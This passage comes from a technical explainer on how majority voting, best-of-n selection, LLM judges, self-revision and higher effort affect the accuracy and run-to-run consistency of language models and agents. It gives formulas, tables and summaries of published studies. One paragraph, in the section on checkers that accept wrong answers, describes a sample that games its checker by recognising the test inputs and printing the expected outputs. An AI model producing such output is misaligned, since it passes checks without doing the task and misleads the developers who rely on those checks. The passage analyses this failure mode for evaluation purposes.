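| 5 | 78.9% | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 74.6% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 101 | 70.6% | 0.99 | 0.70 |

Taking 25 samples instead of one doesn't improve accuracy, but it raises pass^5 from 0.42 to 0.70. The system now answers the easy questions correctly almost every time, but it loses most of the occasional right answers on the hard ones. An office that can learn which questions are hard would probably still choose 25 samples.

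Chen and colleagues give a formula for the number of samples at which accuracy peaks in a two-part test like this one. If a share α of the questions has success rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have success rate p₂, below one half, the peak is near

K = 2 log[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))].

The example gives 4.6, or five samples after rounding to an odd number. The formula applies only when accuracy rises and then falls. Consistency keeps improving as the vote gets larger, even past the number of samples that is best for accuracy.

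Chen and colleagues observed this rise and fall with GPT-3.5 on several multiple-choice tests, averaging each result over 1,000 runs. On high-school physics questions from MMLU, adding votes raised accuracy on the easy questions and lowered it on the hard ones, as the theory predicts. They also showed that a small number of samples is enough to estimate the best number of votes.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) includes a hard mathematics problem about finding the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The right answer is 1/576, but the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B tended to treat all three numbers as greater than 1, which leads to 576. The model answered 576 in 67 of 128 samples and 1/576 in 45.

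If those shares are typical, two single runs agree about 40% of the time, while two votes of 128 samples each agree more than 95% of the time, nearly always on 576. A user who compares two single runs therefore has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong, but voting removes that warning unless the system also reports how close the vote was.

### Answers that cannot be counted

Voting requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. This is simple for a number or a letter, but two correct programs seldom match character for character, and two good letters to a customer almost never do. If all the samples differ, each has one vote and the system has to pick one arbitrarily. The result is no more accurate or repeatable than a single run, although it uses the compute of all the samples.

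A system can sometimes group programs by running them all on the same inputs and counting two as equal if their outputs match. There is no such test for a letter or an essay, so the system has to choose among samples by judging their quality, and the method becomes best-of-n.

### Best-of-n with a perfect checker

If the checker always recognises a right answer, best-of-n succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. If each sample has probability p of being right, the chance of success is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same as pass@n. With p = 0.3, it is 51% for two samples, 83% for five and 97% for ten.

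With best-of-n, the chance that two reruns are both right or both wrong falls from 0.58 with one sample to 0.50 with two, then rises to 0.72 with five and 0.94 with ten. Consistency drops at first because the second sample raises the success rate to about one half, where reruns are most likely to disagree. Further samples raise the success rate well above one half, so reruns agree more often.

The formula applies to each question separately, so putting a test's average success rate into it gives too high a result. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, had an average success rate of 27% on 128 competition mathematics problems. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have included a right answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

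With enough attempts, 98% of problems had at least one right answer, but the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%. Voting misses a right answer that appears only once in a thousand samples, which a perfect checker would find.

Variation between runs helps when the checker is this good. In *Leveraging LLM Inconsistency to Boost Pass@k Performance*, Dalal, Segal and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a programming task several times, changing the background story, wording and variable names, and then submit one solution for each version. The original task's tests could still check every solution. On a public set of programming problems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini both had a higher pass@k with this method than with repeated attempts at the original task.

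Suppose a model solves a task 40% of the time with half of all possible wordings and never with the other half. Five attempts with one randomly chosen wording produce at least one success 46% of the time on average, while five attempts with separately chosen wordings do so 67% of the time. But two runs of the second method have the same outcome only 56% of the time. The first method's runs agree 93% of the time if they keep the same wording, because a bad wording fails every time. With 20 separately chosen wordings, success rises to 99% and agreement between runs to 98%.

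Rewriting a task can also change it. Experts judged about 6% of the rewritten programming tasks to be easier or harder than the original, or to be missing something. The original tests would catch most of the resulting wrong solutions, but without such tests, a faulty rewrite could lead the model to give a good answer to a different question.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Real checkers make mistakes. A test suite may not cover the case where a program fails, and a model that judges answers may accept a persuasive but false argument.

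Suppose a sample is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. Each sample is then both right and accepted with probability a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system picks at random from the accepted answers, and counts as failing when there are none, Iyengar's formula for its success rate is

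(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^n].

As n grows, the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer approaches 1, but the share of accepted answers that are right stays the same. If p = 0.3 and the checker accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones, the chance that a sample is both right and accepted (a) is 0.30, and the chance that it is accepted (s) is 0.37. Success therefore levels off at 0.30/0.37, or about 81%.

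Results on this question also vary between runs. At 81% success, two runs are both right or both wrong only 69% of the time, however many samples each one draws, because each run picks its final answer at random from a mix of right and wrong ones. Taking the first answer that passes instead has the same effect.

The system could vote among the accepted answers instead. In this example, right answers outnumber accepted wrong ones by more than four to one, so with enough samples the vote is almost always right. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this in which a model filters the answers before the system counts the rest. It still has the limits of voting, and on the physics questions its accuracy fell and then rose as they added calls.

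Choosing the highest-scoring answer can be better or worse than choosing at random. As n grows, the result depends less on how good the checker is on average and more on which answers get its highest scores. Suppose 30% of samples are right and score 9 out of 10, while 1% are wrong but score 10 by exploiting a flaw in the checker. One of these might be a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The other 69% are wrong and score below 9.

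| Samples | Perfect checker | Random choice, 10% of wrong answers accepted | Highest score, 1% of samples exploit a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 80% | 88% |
| 100 | 100% | 81% | 37% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 1% |

At ten samples, choosing the highest-scoring answer works better than choosing randomly from the accepted answers, because the exploit usually doesn't appear. At 500, the exploit almost always appears, and the checker always scores it highest. Reruns then agree on right or wrong about 99% of the time because the chosen answer is almost always wrong. A developer who tested this system with ten samples and deployed it with 500 would overestimate its accuracy.

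On hard questions, extra attempts can lead the system to deliver more wrong answers even without an exploit. If a model is right 1% of the time and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers, a single attempt usually fails the check, and the user learns that the system has failed. With 50 attempts, at least one almost always passes, and the system delivers a wrong answer about 91% of the time.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied systems that keep sampling programs until one passes its unit tests. When they counted a wrong program that passes as worse than no program, the best number of attempts was often below ten. They conclude that when tests are imperfect, as in the two programming benchmarks they used, no amount of resampling lets a weak model match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one. With a perfect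 checker, a weak model that sometimes finds a solution can eventually catch up.

A similar gap appears in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic grading with manual review. Accuracy generally rose with more samples under both methods, but the gap between them persisted because some solutions still passed automatic grading and failed manual review. The problem was worse on harder tests.

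A user can estimate a checker's error rates from a small set of questions with known answers. Iyengar's planning method uses such a set to determine how many samples to draw, which models to draw them from, and how much checking to do. On published data from seven benchmarks, the method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

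### Repeating the check

When the checker is a language model, a developer can spend more of the budget judging each candidate several times and averaging the scores. Buvanesh and colleagues tested this on mathematics, programming and puzzles. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B each produced 128 candidate solutions per problem, then scored their own solutions. The team repeated the whole scoring procedure 20 times to see how much the rankings changed.

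They paired every correct solution with every incorrect one. If the incorrect solution in a pair scores at least as high as the correct one with probability q, the ranking error for that pair splits into squared bias, q², and variance, q(1 − q), much like the model's errors described earlier.

With more computation, variance kept falling, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. The team's own scoring method compares candidates in random groups of four. Going from 10 to 20 rounds reduced variance by 19% to 28% and changed squared bias by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error, and extrapolating the trend suggests it would eventually make up 91% to 99%. The selected answer's accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128.

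Averaging scores works much like voting on answers. More rounds make the solution that scores higher on average more likely to rank first. Bias initially falls because this helps correct solutions that outscore incorrect ones on average, but it also makes the wrong order more certain when the incorrect solution has the higher average. Variance fell roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, probably because of pairs with nearly equal average scores, just as near-ties slow down voting.

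The limit also appeared with a much stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro made eight attempts at each command-line task and then chose among them. The success rate of its choices levelled off about nine points below pass@8, while variance kept falling and bias stayed flat.

Changing what the judge was shown helped more than repeating the same judgement. On the problem with the answer 1/576, GPT-OSS-20B scored one of the wrong solutions by itself 20 times and gave it 10 out of 10 19 times. Those scores would have shown the user only that the model was very confident. When it scored the same solution in random groups of four, it gave it a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20 trials. In one group that included a right solution, the model identified the difference between the two answers, reread the question and found the false assumption.

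Using a different model as the judge can also improve accuracy. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3.5-4B's solutions instead of Qwen judging its own, the accuracy of the selected answer rose from 67.6% to 75.0% in mathematics and from 57.0% to 71.6% in programming. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, so the gain doesn't show that using a different judge helps in itself. However, a judge of similar quality to Qwen made different mistakes and disagreed with it on 13.9% of the programming pairs.

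Adding judges can even lower the share of accepted answers that are right. Iyengar found that, on a set of 500 mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Suppose a single judge accepts 90% of right answers, 70% of the deceptive third of wrong answers, and 5% of the other wrong answers. If 30% of samples are right, about 59% of the answers that one judge accepts are right. A majority of many such judges accepts every right answer and every deceptive wrong one, so the share falls to 56%.

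Adding judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of correct ones. This happened with real judges on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA. A larger panel gives more repeatable verdicts in both cases, so repeatable verdicts are not evidence that the judges are right.

### Checking claims instead of counting answers

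A system can also keep the vote but give less weight to answers that fail a check. In *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model list five claims with each solution, any of which would put the answer in doubt if it were false. They then gave the same model only the problem and the claims, and had it look for a decisive flaw in each claim.

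A solution's weight in the vote is the share of its five claims that survive, raised to the fifth power. The weight is 1 if all five survive, 0.33 if one fails, and 0.08 if two fail. In one example, five of eight samples gave the same wrong answer and three gave the right one, but the wrong answers lost enough weight for the right one to win.

In the main comparison, each method had 64 model calls per problem. Plain voting used them all for solutions, while the claim method used 32 for solutions and 32 for checks. The table shows some of the results on HMMT25 and CMIMC25, two sets of problems from student mathematics competitions.

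| Model and test | One run | Vote of 64 | Claim checking | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, HMMT25 | 64.6% | 76.7% | 88.8% | +33% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, HMMT25 | 58.2% | 80.0% | 79.6% | −36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CMIMC25 | 55.0% | 77.5% | 82.2% | −37% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, CMIMC25 | 85.9% | 95.0% | 97.5% | −3% |

Across four models and four tests, claim checking was more accurate than plain voting in 14 of 16 comparisons, equal in one and slightly worse in one. The small differences are weak evidence. On HMMT25, for example, the voting scores are all multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests a single vote on each of 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. Gemma's gains of 7 to 12 points on all four tests are more convincing.

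Xu and colleagues also looked at cases where the vote was wrong but at least one sample was right. GPT-OSS-20B's claim checks corrected about 37% of these votes on average, ranging from 16% to 48% depending on the test and the number of samples. The rest stayed wrong, probably in part because a model that makes a false assumption when solving a problem may make it again when checking the claims.

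The team ran the claim method eight times on every test but published only average accuracy, so the method's effect on consistency between runs is unknown. It could make the runs agree more often or less often. For example, when a clear majority of sampled answers to a question give the same wrong answer, plain voting returns that answer on nearly every run. A check that corrects it on only some runs would raise accuracy but make the runs disagree.

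### Why did voting look unstable in ReasonBENCH?

The current version of Potamitis and colleagues' benchmark seems to contradict the theory. It compares ten ways of organising GPT-4.1 Nano's reasoning, with 30 runs each. Majority voting had the highest run noise (8.11, against 2.71 for a single chain of reasoning) and a lower average score than the single chain. In an earlier version from December 2025, with ten runs, voting instead scored higher than a single chain (15.0 against 8.0) and had a smaller spread relative to its average (0.14 against 0.38).

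The choice of tasks is part of the explanation. Three of the six tasks are writing sonnets, writing programs, and solving puzzles in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. No two sonnets match, and a puzzle can have several correct equations, which would split the vote if the system compared them as text. On such tasks, voting amounts to picking one sample. That explains why voting might not help, but not why its results would vary more than those of a single run.

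The vote was also small, since it used about 4.6 times as many output tokens as a single chain, which suggests about five samples. On a two-answer question with a success rate of 60%, voting over five samples lowers the variance between runs only from 0.24 to 0.22. The theory therefore predicts a modest improvement even where answers can be counted.

Formatting probably caused some of the low scores. When the team clarified the prompts and improved the program that extracts answers, voting rose from 22.8% to 41.0%, slightly above a single chain, which rose from 27.6% to 39.8%. The listed settings also allowed only 200 to 300 tokens per response on every task except the sonnets, so some chains may have ended before they reached an answer. But the prompt and extraction fixes left the spread between runs about as wide as before, so formatting doesn't explain the noise either.

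In theory, voting can increase variance on open questions. Suppose the right answer and one wrong answer each appear in 10% of samples, and all other answers are rare. A single sample is right 10% of the time, with a variance of 0.09. A vote over many samples is right about half the time, with a variance of 0.25. Voting would then also raise the average score a great deal, but in this comparison the average was lower.

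The threefold difference in run noise between voting and a single chain is also hard to interpret, because the reported values don't fit the paper's own definition. The appendix defines run noise by first standardising the scores on each task, so that all strategies' runs together have a variance of 1. It then takes the variance of each strategy's own runs and averages it over the tasks. With equal numbers of runs, the values for the ten strategies should average no more than about 1, but every value in the main comparison is above 1. The reported values must be on a different scale or come from a different calculation.

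The result is a good reason to test a voting system before relying on it, but it is weak evidence against the mathematical argument for voting. Three of the tasks (college science, expert-level exam questions and questions that combine several documents) have short answers that can be counted. A much better test would compare how often reruns agreed on each of those questions with and without voting, and the team's 30 runs are more than enough for that.

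A second ReasonBENCH experiment fits the theory better. Three of the strategies search through partial solutions and use a rough evaluation to decide which to continue. On the number puzzles, ReasonBENCH replaced that evaluation with an exact one and left the search unchanged. The average score rose and the spread between runs shrank for all three strategies.

Higher accuracy alone probably doesn't explain the smaller spread. In the main comparison, no strategy solved more than about 21% of these puzzles. From that level, a higher score would normally widen the spread unless it passed about 79%. Either the exact evaluation brought the strategies close to solving everything, or it made them more consistent than their accuracy would suggest. Exact evaluation is easy for a puzzle with four numbers, because a program can try every way of combining them, but few tasks that people give language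 models allow it.

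## Does revising an answer step by step settle it or unsettle it?

Revision settles an answer when the model has reliable feedback about which answers to keep. Without feedback, a model may change right answers to wrong ones about as often as it corrects wrong ones, so accuracy can stay flat while individual answers keep changing. Most of the evidence concerns accuracy or changes between rounds. Researchers have rarely rerun a whole chain of revisions to see whether it ends at the same answer.

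In the simplest kind of revision, software shows the model the question and its previous answer and asks it to review that answer. Some versions also ask for a written critique before the new answer. Software can also prolong the original reasoning. When the model is about to end its reasoning, the software blocks the end marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues.

### A model with two states

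Let a be the chance that one round of revision turns a wrong answer right, and b the chance that it turns a right answer wrong. If accuracy is A before a round, it is A(1 − b) + (1 − A)a afterwards. Accuracy stops changing when A = a/(a + b).

If each round of revision corrects 20% of the wrong answers (a = 0.2) and spoils 5% of the right ones (b = 0.05), accuracy settles at 80%. After that, each round corrects the answers to 4% of all questions and spoils the answers to another 4%. So 8% of questions switch between right and wrong in every round, even though accuracy stays at 80%.

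Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the accuracy after t rounds:

A_t = L + (1 − a − b)^t (A_0 − L), where L = a/(a + b).

In the example, a model that starts at 60% accuracy reaches 65% after one round and 75% after five, while a model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% after one round. Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight older models over five rounds. Curves calculated from a single round closely matched the measured ones, and accuracy converged to the same level from different starting points.

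Revision can affect reruns much more than accuracy. Suppose System A, which always solves the same 80% of questions, starts revising its answers with these values of a and b, and the switches on each rerun are independent.

| Rounds of revision | Accuracy | Chance that two runs are both right or both wrong | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.37 |
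| Very many | 80% | 0.68 | 0.33 |

Revision has turned System A into System B. This happens because a and b are the same for every question, so after enough revisions every question has the same chance of being right, whatever its first answer was. With real questions, a and b vary. A question with a = 0.4 and b = 0.01 ends up right 98% of the time, and one with the two values swapped ends up right 2% of the time. On a test of such questions, revision would make reruns agree almost always.

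### How often answers change

In the best-known result on self-correction, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that models often failed to improve their reasoning by reviewing it without feedback. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* that some reports of success had used the correct answers to guide revision. Using them to decide when to stop prevents the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one, but real users can't do this.

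Newer measurements are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models, including reasoning models, on up to three tests. One round of revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Stav and colleagues tested five models and found that revision improved pooled results on every benchmark.

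The table gives some of their results. The BoolQ and GSM8K rows come from Zhang and the others from Stav and colleagues. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) has expert-level questions. Solving a SAT problem means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts and percentages.

| Model and test | Accuracy before → after | a | b | Questions that switched |
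|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92.5% → 92.2% | 27% | 2.5% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% → 86.1% | 48% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% → 88.2% | 35% | 5% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% → 34.5% | 20% | 38% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% → 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% → 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 18% |

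Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on BBEH changed by only half a point, but a quarter of its results switched between right and wrong. Phi-4-reasoning-plus corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right answers to wrong ones. It was ten times as likely to correct a given wrong answer as to change a given right one to wrong, but it started with twelve times as many right answers as wrong ones. Zhang points out that this imbalance matters most for models that already answer most questions correctly. The Phi-4 result should be read with caution because a 1,024-token limit cut off about half of the initial traces.

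These switches don't necessarily make reruns disagree, because a model could change the same right answers to wrong ones every time. Neither study reports how often repeating a revision switched the same answers.

Models spoil right answers mainly by finding mistakes that aren't there. *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, had five models without a reasoning mode correct their own answers, which made 342 answers worse and 233 better. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a sound solution. Zhang tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, and every prompt lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it least, while more forceful instructions to switch answers added more spoiled answers than repaired ones.

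A model can also be bad at recognising its own mistakes. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised flaws in 17% of its own faulty solutions and 44% of another model's. More accurate models may repair a smaller share of their errors, because their remaining errors are harder to fix. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model repaired 5 of its 30 errors (17%) on mathematics problems, while the much weaker GPT-3.5 repaired 45 of 168 (27%). That difference could easily be due to chance, because the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors.

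### Is a revision more than another attempt?

If the model ignored its earlier answer, a would equal the question's success rate p, and b would equal 1 − p. Revision would then double the compute without changing accuracy or consistency.

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared models revising an answer they were shown with models answering again without seeing it, with ten runs of each. On four-choice mathematics questions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions for four of five models, and revision lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. When the models guessed a film reviewer's rating from the review, revision made all five less accurate. Part of that loss came from a prompt that attributed the earlier answer to "another annotator" and asked the model to agree or disagree with it.

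Tao and colleagues conclude that a model without outside information merely generates its answer again. Their data include an exception on a test of reasoning about time, where revision raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8%. This gain is significant by their own test, although they state in the paper that there is no such case.

They also argue that models can detect some of their errors, because on the mathematics questions they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. But answering again from scratch would produce a similar pattern without any error detection. If a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question, a fresh attempt changes 20% of its right answers and at least 80% of its wrong ones, a ratio of at least four.

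For two newer models, the team reports the spread of scores over five runs. Revision lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.2% to 83.1% and raised the standard deviation from 0.35 to 0.75 points. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and its standard deviation rose from 0.27 to 0.50 points. This is some of the most direct evidence that revision unsettles results, but it is weak because five runs per condition would show an increase this large about one time in ten for each model even if revision had no effect on the spread.

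### Feedback that protects right answers

Tao and colleagues also told each model whether its previous answer was right, without revealing the correct one. The models then kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers, so b was at most about 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose to 87.2%, compared with 80.7% when it revised without feedback.

The same signal helped much less with wrong answers. A model that ruled out its previous choice and guessed among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 37% of its wrong answers and DeepSeek-R1 41%, but GPT-4o only matched the guessing rate, and Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large corrected just 17%. For the weaker models, most of the benefit came from not changing right answers.

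If revision never turns a right answer wrong (b = 0), accuracy after t rounds is 1 − (1 − a)^t (1 − A_0), where a is the chance that a round corrects a wrong answer and A_0 is the starting accuracy. With a = 0.2, a model that starts at 60% reaches 87% after five rounds and 96% after ten. Given enough rounds, any question with a above zero ends up right on every rerun, so this kind of feedback improves both accuracy and consistency.

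SAT problems come close to this case without outside help, because a model can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. No model in Stav and colleagues' tests changed more than 2.1% of all SAT answers from right to wrong, compared with up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE.

Faulty feedback can make the system settle on a wrong answer. If an incorrect program passes an incomplete set of tests, the system receives no error message and stops revising, so that program becomes final. Lowering b helps only if the feedback doesn't also stop the system from revising wrong answers.

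### Forcing the model to go on

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) popularized the "Wait" method in *s1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 worked examples, then made it continue by adding "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. In their illustration, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to answer. After "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

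Forcing the model to continue by blocking its end marker raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more of the 30 problems. The gain levelled off at about six extensions, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, examined the published outputs and found that the answers to most problems never changed, while a few switched back and forth. For example, the model solved only one of two problems after one "Wait" and only the other after two. Beyond four extensions, accuracy went up and down because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem.

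Wu ran four other models on the same test, three times each. A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept its previous answer about 98% of the time, and its accuracy stayed at 77.8%. DeepSeek-V3 kept 85% of its answers after the first "Wait" and 98% after the second, when its response was usually a word-for-word copy of the previous one. When a model repeats itself like this, a and b are both very low. Its answer is stable within a run, but the repetition doesn't make separate runs more likely to agree.

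### Does extra reasoning only widen the spread?

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) pushed the method much further in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, using three small models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at an average of 385 reasoning tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

They attribute even the early gain to wider variation in the answers, and call it an illusion. Their argument treats an answer as a number drawn from a normal distribution with variance σ². The reward is a bell curve around the correct value, with variance r², and d is the distance between the two centres. The expected reward is then proportional to

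(σ² + r²)^(−1/2) × exp[−d² / (2(σ² + r²))].

The reward is highest when σ² = d² − r². If the model's typical answer is far from the correct one (d > r), more spread at first raises the reward by bringing some answers closer, then lowers it by scattering them too widely. If d is smaller than r, any extra spread lowers the reward.

As evidence, the team measured entropy, which is higher when outputs are more varied. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved by 1.5 points, and reached 3.0 as accuracy fell to 78.3%. These figures probably reflect differences in wording as well as in final answers. With 78% of answers right, an entropy of 3.0 from final answers alone would require the wrong answers to each question to be spread over more than a thousand values, even if the team measured it in bits. The figures therefore don't show how much less often reruns gave the same answer.

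The early gain could also come from corrected mistakes, as in the raspberry example. Majority voting could help separate the two explanations. In Ghosal and colleagues' model, extra reasoning does not move the centre of the distribution, so the most common answer should stay the same. If a vote among extended runs were more accurate than a vote among ordinary ones, reasoning would have improved too. Either way, accuracy clearly falls later, at least for small models under repeated forcing.

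### Revision or parallel samples at the same cost

Ghosal and colleagues also divided the 16,000 tokens among several independent traces and took a vote on the answer. Voting raised the smallest model's accuracy on GSM8K by 10.1 points over a single ordinary run, whereas forced continuation lowered it by 11.8 points.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, found the same advantage for parallel sampling in competition mathematics and programming, with models up to Gemini 2.5 Flash. In programming, the advantage held even when the models received error messages from failed tests. The researchers compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens, and later rounds used few tokens. After several rounds with access to the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens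 on average.

Gu and colleagues think that revision explores too little. On a scale where 1 means identical, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.88 when it wrote them independently and 0.96 when it wrote them in a chain of revisions. On one mathematics problem, Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer, 147, in its seventh and eighth rounds, with nearly the same argument. Taking a vote among the rounds of a chain didn't close the gap.

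The two-state model shows why such a vote gains so little. The correctness of successive answers has a correlation of 1 − a − b, which is 0.75 in the earlier example. In a long chain, about seven answers provide as much information as one independent sample.

Revision beats voting in some comparisons. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared the two on graduate-level science questions at equal budgets, from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens, and found revision 6.6 to 8.9 points more accurate. It used an instruction-following Qwen3 model without a separate reasoning mode. Such a model may gain more from reviewing its answer than one that already checks its work in its reasoning trace. In line with this, *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that extra self-correction added little for reasoning models.

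With a reliable checker, revision also works better than independent sampling at large budgets. In *ReAPO* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model got a second try at AIME problems after a checker rejected its first. It matched the success rate of 2,048 independent attempts with about 40% fewer responses. With only a handful of attempts, independent sampling was slightly better.

### Higher effort with and without feedback

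*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied both effort and feedback. An agent reads the source code of a real program and must construct an input that makes the program take a particular branch. In one mode the agent can test candidate inputs and learn how close they came, and in the other it gets no feedback. The open-weight model GLM-5.1 attempted the same 60 tasks once in each mode at each effort setting.

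| Effort | Passed with feedback | Passed without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 of 60 (25.0%) | 4 of 60 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 of 60 (28.3%) | 2 of 60 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 of 60 (38.3%) | 11 of 60 (18.3%) |

The dip without feedback is only two tasks, so it may not be a different pattern from the steady rise with feedback. The rise from 15 to 23 is also uncertain, because a gap that large would appear about one time in eight if effort made no difference and the trials were independent. In the main comparison, GLM-5.1 ran in the same agent program at its default effort and passed 14 tasks with feedback and one without, both fewer than at any of the three named settings. Shi and colleagues also advise caution about the effect of effort.

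The effect of feedback is much clearer. Across the three settings, GLM-5.1 passed 55 of 180 trials with feedback and 17 of 180 without. It passed more tasks at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it. Feedback mattered less for Qwen3.8-Max, the strongest model in the comparison, which passed 33 tasks with it and 30 without. GLM-5.1 had only one trial per task at each setting, so these results can't show whether it would pass the same tasks again.

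## Does higher effort make agents succeed every time?

Higher effort usually makes an agent more likely to complete a task, but it doesn't guarantee success. In the strongest positive result, the share of flawless runs on one programming project rose from 28% to 89%. On broader tests, agents at high effort settings still pass many tasks on some runs and fail them on others.

### Why long tasks are harder to repeat

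An agent may need dozens of steps to finish a task, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. If each step succeeds independently with probability 0.99 and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes a 50-step task with probability 0.99^50, or 61%, and its pass^5 is only 8%. Halving the error rate per step raises the success rate to 78% and pass^5 to 29%, so a small improvement at each step makes a large difference to the whole task.

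Agents also tend to take more steps at higher effort. If the number of steps doubled while the error rate halved, the success rate would be back at 61%. The extra steps help only if the agent uses them to do necessary work it would otherwise have skipped, or to find and fix its mistakes.

Some mistakes can't be repaired. A coding agent can read a failed test and edit the file again, but if an airline's agent refunds the wrong booking, the airline may never get the money back.

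### What Princeton's consistency scores measure

Rabanser and colleagues measured agent consistency across more models than most studies have. The current version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks and 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench*. (The original airline set had 50 tasks, but earlier research found errors in the other 24.) According to the paper, each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

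Accuracy rose steadily over those two years. Reliability, in the team's broad sense, improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than other models, but not significantly more consistent on *τ-bench*. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they can approach a task in more ways.

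An earlier version of the formula for outcome consistency was wrong. Let p̂ be the share of a task's K runs that succeed. The original score was 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the results to p̂(1 − p̂), the largest variance possible at that success rate. The variance included the usual correction for small samples, which multiplies it by K/(K − 1). With five runs, any task with mixed results scored 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the formula raised to zero. A task scored 1 if all five runs agreed and 0 otherwise, so the average was the share of tasks with unanimous results.

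According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the small-sample correction caused the zero scores. But dropping that correction would not have been enough. Results that are either 0 or 1 always have a variance of p̂(1 − p̂), so the ratio would have been 1 and every mixed task would still have scored zero. The new formula works because it also changes the divisor to 0.25, the largest variance at any success rate, which gives (2p̂ − 1)².

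| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

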